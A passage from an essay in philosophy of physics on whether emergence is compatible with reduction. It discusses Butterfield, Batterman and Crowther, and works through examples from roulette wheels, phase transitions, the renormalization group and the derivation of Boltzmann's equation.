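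A gap remains because the equation also allows combinations of different structures. Many molecules, for instance, have left-handed and right-handed forms. An isolated molecule could be in a state that combines them equally, but chemists find molecules with one form or the other. Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert argue that this is just the measurement problem, the general puzzle of why measurements have definite results when quantum mechanics seems to imply combinations of them. If so, the gap lies within physics rather than between physics and chemistry.

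Butterfield thinks Hendry's view is false, and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that quantum chemistry had refuted Broad. Eric Scerri disputed McLaughlin's claim, and *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) argues that the reduction of chemistry is incomplete because it relies on a mixture of quantum and classical models. Chemists do usually work this way, so they have rarely made the strict deductions that definitional extension requires. But using approximations isn't evidence for new forces. Physicists can model the hydrogen molecule without holding its nuclei fixed, and the energy they calculate for splitting it agrees with experiment to better than one part in ten million. This leaves very little room for an extra force in that molecule, though it doesn't answer Hendry's question about ethanol, because hydrogen has no rival structures.

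### What "novel" means

Critics can raise a dilemma for Butterfield's definition of emergence. If "novel" means "not definable from T_b", then no novel theory is a definitional extension of T_b, so emergence excludes reduction by definition. If it means "striking", then whether something is emergent depends on who is judging. Butterfield concedes that being striking is likely to be subjective.

Butterfield's treatment of truth in arithmetic makes the problem worse. Tarski proved that truth in arithmetic isn't definable from addition and multiplication, so it should be novel in the first sense. Butterfield says that "by my lights" it isn't novel, because the facts about addition and multiplication determine which sentences are true. But he can't use such determination as a general test for ruling out novelty, since he also thinks that some novel behaviour supervenes on T_b. His judgements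 about examples therefore rest on the looser idea of striking features.

The best reply is that novelty is relative to the comparison class, which needn't be the whole of T_b. No hinged pair of rods has a fixed angle, but geometry lets us define "has a fixed angle" and deduce that triangles do. Once we have chosen the class, it is an objective matter whether its members have the feature. *Emergence* (2025) takes a similar view. It says that we can't reduce an emergent property to properties of the parts, because the parts don't have it. But it cites Butterfield's examples to show that novelty doesn't rule out reducing one theory to another.

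This reply makes the compatibility of emergence and reduction less surprising. Butterfield introduces emergence as a relation between T_t and T_b, and says that T_t can both reduce to T_b and emerge from it. In the reply, T_t reduces to one thing and is novel compared with another, usually something weaker, so emergence and reduction are clearly compatible. Nagel's clock example already had this structure, since the clock's temperature is emergent relative to mechanics but not relative to a richer set of theories.

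The choice of class also needs some restriction, or too much counts as novel. Nagel noticed this problem in the doctrine of emergent evolution. A square standing on one corner looks different from a square resting on its side. If this difference counts as a new property, nearly every change produces one, and the doctrine amounts to little more than the claim that things change. Robustness excludes some trivial cases, but not the three rods, which few people would call emergent. Butterfield accepts this vagueness because he doubts that "emergence" has a single best meaning.

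Franklin (2026) argues in *Against Rigour* that the pursuit of rigour in recent debates about reduction in physics has distracted philosophers from the questions that led them to the subject. The argument has some force against philosophers who might ask for a more exact definition here, because a formal definition of "striking" wouldn't tell us anything about boiling water. But people who disagree about whether boiling is emergent should at least state what they are comparing it with, and they can do that without any formal apparatus.

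### Novelty and autonomy

Crowther agrees with Butterfield that emergence and reduction have no necessary connection. But she notes that all his examples in *Less is Different* involve limits, so a critic could accept them and still insist that emergence excludes reduction in all other cases. She also thinks that asking whether a derivation is possible often distracts from more interesting features of the physics. Her *Decoupling emergence and reduction in physics* develops an account of emergence that relies on novelty and autonomy and doesn't mention reduction.

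On this account, T_t has to depend on T_b, describe different physics using different variables, and be largely unaffected by changes in the details of T_b. Sound in water is an example. Its speed is √(K/ρ), where K measures how strongly the water resists compression and ρ is the water's density. K is about 2.2 billion pascals and ρ is about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, so the speed is roughly 1,480 metres per second. Any liquid with the same K and ρ would carry sound at the same speed, whatever its molecules were like, so we can learn very little about the molecules by measuring the speed.

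Margaret Morrison objects that this kind of autonomy is too common to be sufficient for emergence. Crowther answers that if it occurs throughout nature, that is a reason to study it. Autonomy also has an advantage over novelty, because physicists can calculate how much a change in the molecules would affect T_t, and the answer doesn't depend on what anyone finds striking. Autonomy resembles robustness in this respect, so Crowther in effect gives more weight to the clearer half of Butterfield's definition.

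*Spacetime from Entanglement* (2026) contrasts this approach with the "radical" emergence that many philosophers have in mind, in which nothing at the lower level could explain the higher. It prefers Crowther's version to simply claiming that emergence is compatible with reduction, because the emphasis on novelty keeps the two distinct.

*Why Isn't There Only Physics?* makes the stronger claim that reductions can explain why higher-level descriptions are novel and autonomous. The formula for the speed of sound fits this well. Audible sound waves in water are at least several centimetres long, while neighbouring molecules are less than a billionth of a metre apart. Each part of the wave therefore contains an enormous number of molecules, and their individual differences average out, so the speed depends only on K and ρ.

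## Deducing new behaviour by taking a limit

When Butterfield deduces new behaviour by taking a limit, his premises cover an infinite sequence of finite systems, and his conclusion is about the limit of that sequence as some number N goes to infinity. Similarly, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on are all less than 1, but their limit is exactly 1.

### Red and black

Butterfield's simplest example comes from Henri Poincaré. A roulette wheel has alternating red and black cells, and the croupier's habits and friction may favour some parts of the wheel. Why does red still come up about half the time?

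Let the wheel's stopping point be a number x between 0 and 1. Divide this interval into N red and N black cells of equal width, alternating, with red first. Suppose the probability density is 2x, which strongly favours the high end. We can pair each red cell with the black cell after it. Since each cell has width 1/(2N), the density is higher by 1/N at each point of the black cell than at the matching point of the red one. The black cell is therefore more probable by 1/N × 1/(2N), or 1/(2N²). Over all N pairs, black is more probable by 1/(2N), so

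P(red) = 1/2 − 1/(4N)

With 18 red cells, as on a casino wheel, this is 0.486. With 500 it is 0.4995. The limit is exactly one half, which no finite number of cells gives.

The result is robust as well as novel, because other densities give the same limit. If the density's slope is never steeper than M, the same reasoning shows that P(red) differs from one half by at most M/(8N), which goes to zero as N grows.

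We have to choose the density before we choose N, because for any given N, some density makes red certain. With 18 red cells, for example, the density could be zero on every black cell and rise to a peak in each red one, with slopes of 288. If we keep that density and divide the wheel more finely, 36,000 red cells are enough to bring the probability within 0.001 of one half. So T_b implies that red and black are equally probable for any density if it includes the limit, but not if it describes only wheels with some fixed number of cells.

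The limit is a fact about finite wheels, so the example doesn't require an infinite one. An infinite wheel couldn't exist, because the total width of infinitely many equal cells would be either zero or infinite. Casinos need the result to hold only approximately. Eberhard Hopf later obtained the same result for a fixed number of cells by letting the wheel spin faster and faster.

### Phase transitions

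Phase transitions are abrupt changes, such as water boiling or a magnet reversing direction. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (Butterfield and Bouatta 2011) uses them as its main example of novel behaviour that we can deduce by taking a limit.

In statistical mechanics, the probability of a state with energy H is proportional to exp(−H/k_BT). The sum of these exponentials over all states is the partition function, Z, and the free energy is F = −k_BT ln Z. Differentiating F gives many other quantities. For example, the magnetization of a magnet is, up to sign, the derivative of F with respect to the external magnetic field. Thermodynamics represents a phase transition by a singularity in F, a point where F or one of its derivatives jumps or becomes infinite. But in a typical model with finitely many particles, Z is a sum of smooth, positive functions, so ln Z is smooth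 and F has no singularity. Butterfield and Bouatta admit that this argument isn't a rigorous theorem. They mention a 1937 meeting at which Hendrik Kramers held a vote on whether an infinite limit was needed.

A toy magnet shows what happens as N grows. Suppose its N atoms hold one another so firmly in line that they all point up or all point down. In a field of strength h, in suitable units, these two states have energies −Nh and Nh, measured in multiples of k_BT. Their probabilities are then proportional to e^(Nh) and e^(−Nh), and the average magnetization per atom is

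(e^(Nh) − e^(−Nh))/(e^(Nh) + e^(−Nh)) = tanh(Nh)

| N | Magnetization at h = 0.001 | Slope of the curve at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0997 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.7616 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.999999996 | 10,000 |

Each of these curves is smooth, but in the limit the magnetization is −1 for negative h and 1 for positive h, so it jumps at h = 0.

Taking a limit doesn't always produce a transition. The jump comes from the forces that align the atoms. Without those forces, the average magnetization would be tanh(h) for every N, so the limit would be smooth too.

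In 1952 Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee found a general way to describe what the limit adds. They looked for complex numbers at which Z is zero, since F can have a singularity only at such a point or where such points accumulate. In the toy magnet, Z = e^(Nh) + e^(−Nh), and the zeros nearest h = 0 are the imaginary numbers ±iπ/(2N). A field's strength is always a real number, so a finite magnet has no transition. As N grows, the zeros approach h = 0, where the jump appears.

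### Singular limits

Robert Batterman has argued, most fully in his 2002 book *The Devil in the Details*, that limits like this one block reduction. He calls a limit singular if the behaviour at the limit differs in kind from the behaviour on the way there. When a limit isn't singular, as with Newtonian momentum at low speeds, we can think of T_t as an approximation to T_b. But every finite magnet has a smooth free energy and the infinite one doesn't, so T_t seems to describe something that no finite version of T_b can provide. Batterman also held that the discontinuities are physically real. Butterfield quotes his remark that "no de-idealizing story is possible even in principle", meaning that we can't explain the transition by putting the finite number of atoms back in. Batterman accepts, though, that the water in a kettle consists of finitely many molecules, and he later suggested speaking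 of a qualitative change rather than a real singularity.

Butterfield replies that the mystery comes from asking only whether a curve is smooth. The answer changes abruptly at the limit, even though the curves approach it gradually. In the toy magnet, the free energy per atom, in units of k_BT, is −ln(2 cosh(Nh))/N. In the limit it becomes −|h|, which has a sharp corner at zero. The two never differ by more than (ln 2)/N, which for 10²² atoms is less than 10⁻²², too small for any instrument to detect. Physicists can therefore use the limit because it is convenient and accurate, without believing that anything is infinite. Taking the limit literally would even make the model less realistic, since a large enough magnet would collapse under its own gravity.

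John Norton draws a related distinction between the limit of a property and the property of a limiting system. Suppose we stretch a ball of radius 1 into a longer and longer ellipsoid, keeping the radius of its middle cross-section fixed. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoid itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder, for which the ratio is 2. To describe long ellipsoids, we should therefore use 2.36 rather than the cylinder's ratio. Norton thinks that physicists usually need only limits of properties, which are facts about finite systems.

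Patricia Palacios combines Nagel's kind of reduction with the limits Nickles described. On her view, phase transitions reduce to statistical mechanics if the quantities T_t describes have nearly the same values in large finite systems as in the limit. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg similarly describe transitions in real materials as "incipient singularities".

These replies succeed against Batterman's argument as long as we specify what T_t contains. If T_t includes the claim that a real magnet's free energy has a corner, then finite statistical mechanics contradicts it, and we can deduce only a corrected theory in which the corner is very slightly rounded. If T_t instead describes the limit of the free energy, we can deduce it exactly. In both cases, though, proving that the values converge isn't enough, because they could still be far from the limit at 10²² atoms. We also need a bound on the error,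 such as (ln 2)/N. For most realistic models, nobody has such a simple bound, and Butterfield and Bouatta concede that most systems don't even have a well-defined limit of this kind.

### Universality

Batterman's argument is more persuasive when applied to critical points. Below a fluid's critical temperature T_c, its liquid and vapour can exist side by side. As the temperature rises towards T_c, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, where β is about 0.326. The difference roughly halves when the temperature gets eight times closer to T_c. Fluids as different as xenon and carbon dioxide have the same β, and so do magnets whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis. Physicists call this agreement universality.

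They explain it using the renormalization group, a method that Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s:

1. Divide the material into blocks two atoms wide, and describe each block with a single variable.
2. Find the forces between blocks that give the same large-scale behaviour as the original forces between atoms.
3. Shrink the blocks to the size of the original atoms, and repeat.

Most differences between materials get smaller with each repetition. Different materials at their critical points therefore approach the same set of forces, called a fixed point because another repetition leaves it unchanged. The way forces near the fixed point change with each repetition determines β.

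Adding random numbers works in much the same way. If we draw many independent numbers from a lopsided distribution with an average of zero and replace each pair with its sum divided by √2, the spread stays the same, but the skewness, a standard measure of lopsidedness, is divided by √2. After 20 rounds, each result combines about a million of the original numbers, and the skewness is 1,024 times smaller. Very different distributions all approach the same bell curve, which is the fixed point.

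This explains why xenon and a magnet have the same β, whereas deducing β separately for each would not. But Batterman points out that the explanation seems to need an infinite system. In a material at its critical point, fluctuations at distant places are correlated. Each repetition halves the range of these correlations, measured in blocks, so the range can stay the same, as it must at a fixed point, only if it is zero or infinite. At the fixed point that explains critical behaviour the range is infinite, which is impossible in a finite sample.

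However, a finite sample can come close. A piece of material a few centimetres (10⁸ atoms) across allows about 26 halvings. In this class of materials, the slowest-shrinking difference falls by about 44 per cent each time, so less than a millionth of it is left after 26 repetitions. Palacios points out that this explanation involves a second limit, in the number of repetitions, which the debate had mostly overlooked.

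Butterfield and Bouatta's main example of novel behaviour in finite systems is cross-over, in which a system changes from one kind of universal behaviour to another. In a thin magnetic film, the range of the correlations grows as the temperature approaches T_c. The film behaves like a three-dimensional magnet while this range is much smaller than its thickness, and like a two-dimensional one, for which β is 0.125, once the range is much greater.

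Morrison, who doubted that autonomy was enough for emergence, thinks the renormalization group supports a stronger kind of emergence. She argues that if critical behaviour would be the same whatever the atoms were like, we can't explain it by describing the atoms. This is right about the details that don't matter, but physicists learn which ones those are by starting from the forces between atoms and calculating what happens to them. The irrelevance of those details is therefore itself a conclusion from T_b. It also has limits, since β depends on the number of dimensions and on the directions in which the atoms can point.

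Vincent Ardourel and Sorin Bangu question another part of the case for reduction, the suggestion that finite-size scaling shows we need only finite systems. This theory predicts how the peaks in a material's properties shift and become rounder in smaller samples. Ardourel and Bangu argue that it can't settle the dispute because it combines finite and infinite systems, since the exponents in its formulas describe infinite ones. They are right that physicists haven't eliminated infinite systems from these calculations. Whether this matters for reduction depends on whether the infinite systems contain anything that the finite ones don't determine.

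Benjamin Feintzeig has addressed this question by asking why we wanted definability and deducibility in the first place. He answers that they guarantee that T_b leaves us no alternative to T_t and that T_t adds no information. He then proves that the properties of infinite systems in statistical mechanics meet this standard. We start with quantities that belong to finite regions, such as the average magnetization of a block, and add the limits that these quantities approach as the regions grow. If we know the expected values of the original quantities in some state, we can extend them continuously to the new quantities in only one way. Similarly, if we know the value of a continuous function at every fraction, we also know its value at √2.

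This shows that the facts about finite regions determine the new quantities, given a notion of convergence. If we include calculus in the logic of T_b, we can also define these quantities explicitly as limits. But Feintzeig's result doesn't replace the error bounds, because it concerns which quantities an infinite system has, not how closely a particular finite system resembles it.

### From colliding spheres to fluids

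In 1900 David Hilbert asked mathematicians to work out the limits that lead from atoms to the laws of continuous fluids, as part of the sixth problem on his famous list. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), physicists already regarded the descriptions at different scales as compatible, but mathematicians wanted a proof. The intermediate step is Boltzmann's equation of 1872, which describes a gas using the density f of molecules at each time t, position x and velocity v:

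(∂_t + v·∇_x)f = αQ(f, f)

The left side would be zero if the molecules flew freely. Q is the number of molecules that collisions knock into velocity v minus the number they knock out of it. α measures how frequent collisions are. The formula for Q assumes that two molecules about to collide are statistically independent. But collisions create correlations, so mathematicians needed to prove that molecules stay nearly independent.

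They take N hard spheres of diameter ε in three dimensions and let N go to infinity and ε go to zero while keeping Nε² equal to α. Harold Grad had identified this as the right limit. A moving sphere hits any other whose centre lies within ε of its path, so the number it hits per unit of distance is proportional to Nε², which stays fixed. The spheres' total volume is proportional to Nε³ and goes to zero. If α is 1 and the box has sides of length 1, a million spheres each have a diameter of 0.001 and together fill about 0.05 per cent of the box.

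Oscar Lanford derived Boltzmann's equation in this limit in 1975, but only for a small fraction of the average time between one molecule's collisions. In air, that is less than a billionth of a second. Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, removed this restriction. They make three main assumptions:

- At the start, the spheres' positions and velocities are random and independent, with the same density f₀, except that spheres can't overlap.
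- f₀ doesn't vary too sharply from place to place, and it falls off at high speeds at least as fast as a bell curve.
- Boltzmann's equation has a solution that starts from f₀ and falls off in the same way up to some time t_fin.

They prove that, if ε is small enough, the actual density of molecules stays close to the solution until t_fin, however long that is. The difference, added up over all positions and velocities, is at most ε^θ, where θ > 0 depends only on the number of dimensions. Groups of molecules also remain nearly independent. The main difficulty was that molecules can collide after they have already influenced one another, directly or through a chain of other collisions. The proof sorts the possible collision histories by how many such collisions they contain. Each additional one reduces a history's probability by a factor of a positive power of ε, which outweighs the growth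 in the number of histories.

In that theorem the gas spreads out through infinite space, so its molecules eventually stop colliding. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, extended the result to a flat torus, where the same few molecules can collide any number of times. They then let α go to infinity as well and obtained two standard sets of equations for fluids. The compressible Euler equations leave out friction, while the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations include friction and heat flow but apply here only close to equilibrium. In these Euler equations, the pressure is the density multiplied by the temperature, in suitable units, which is the Boyle–Charles law again, now for a moving gas whose temperature varies from place to place.

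Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, in large part for this work, according to Kenig's *On particles and waves* (2026). But the theorems cover only some fluids. According to *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025), the limit produces "a rescaled gas", not a true fluid, and Hilbert's problem is still open. The objection is fair for water, whose molecules are packed together, but Deng and his colleagues claim to have solved the problem only for a thin gas of hard spheres. Kenig also describes a more direct route from particles to fluids that avoids Boltzmann's equation, but mathematicians have made progress on it only by adding assumptions such as artificial random forces. According to *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, the fluid theorems also require smooth solutions, which rules out shock waves, and the derivation is still an open problem for molecules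 whose forces have no fixed range.

We also learn little from the theorems about any real quantity of gas. In the 2025 version, α and t_fin may grow as ε shrinks, but each must stay far below the square root of log |log ε|. For air in a box one metre wide, ε is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and this square root is less than 2, whereas α is in the millions. Physicists have good experimental evidence that Boltzmann's equation works for thin gases, and the equation now follows from mechanics in the limit, but the proof doesn't yet give a useful error bound for a room full of air.

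### Irreversibility

Boltzmann's equation implies that entropy never decreases, so a gas spreads through a box and doesn't gather again in one corner. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that no one could derive such a one-way law from Newton's reversible laws.

Deng and colleagues suggest that their theorem could be seen as justifying the emergence of an irreversible theory from a reversible one, at least near equilibrium. But some philosophers of physics had already pointed out that Lanford's theorem is symmetric in time. If the molecules are independent at time 0, we can reverse all their velocities and apply the theorem again, which implies that entropy was also higher before time 0 if the gas was already isolated then. To conclude that entropy only rises towards the future, we have to assume that independence holds at the beginning of the process and ignore what the laws imply about earlier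 times.

The proof also keeps track of information that Boltzmann's equation discards, namely the record of past collisions back to time 0. Deng and colleagues explain why a simpler proof, which would show that the molecules are still nearly independent after a short time τ and then start again from there, can't work if it measures the departure from independence only by its overall size. Reversing every velocity at time τ doesn't change that size, so the same argument would apply to the reversed gas and imply that its entropy keeps rising too. But the reversed gas retraces its path to its starting state, where entropy was lower. So the correlations at time τ, however small they are overall, must contain a record of past collisions.

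Loschmidt's reversed gas doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption of independence, because its molecules have exactly the correlations needed to return them to where they came from. It is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem. Like the statistical assumption in Nagel's derivation of the Boyle–Charles law, independence is a premise that doesn't follow from mechanics.
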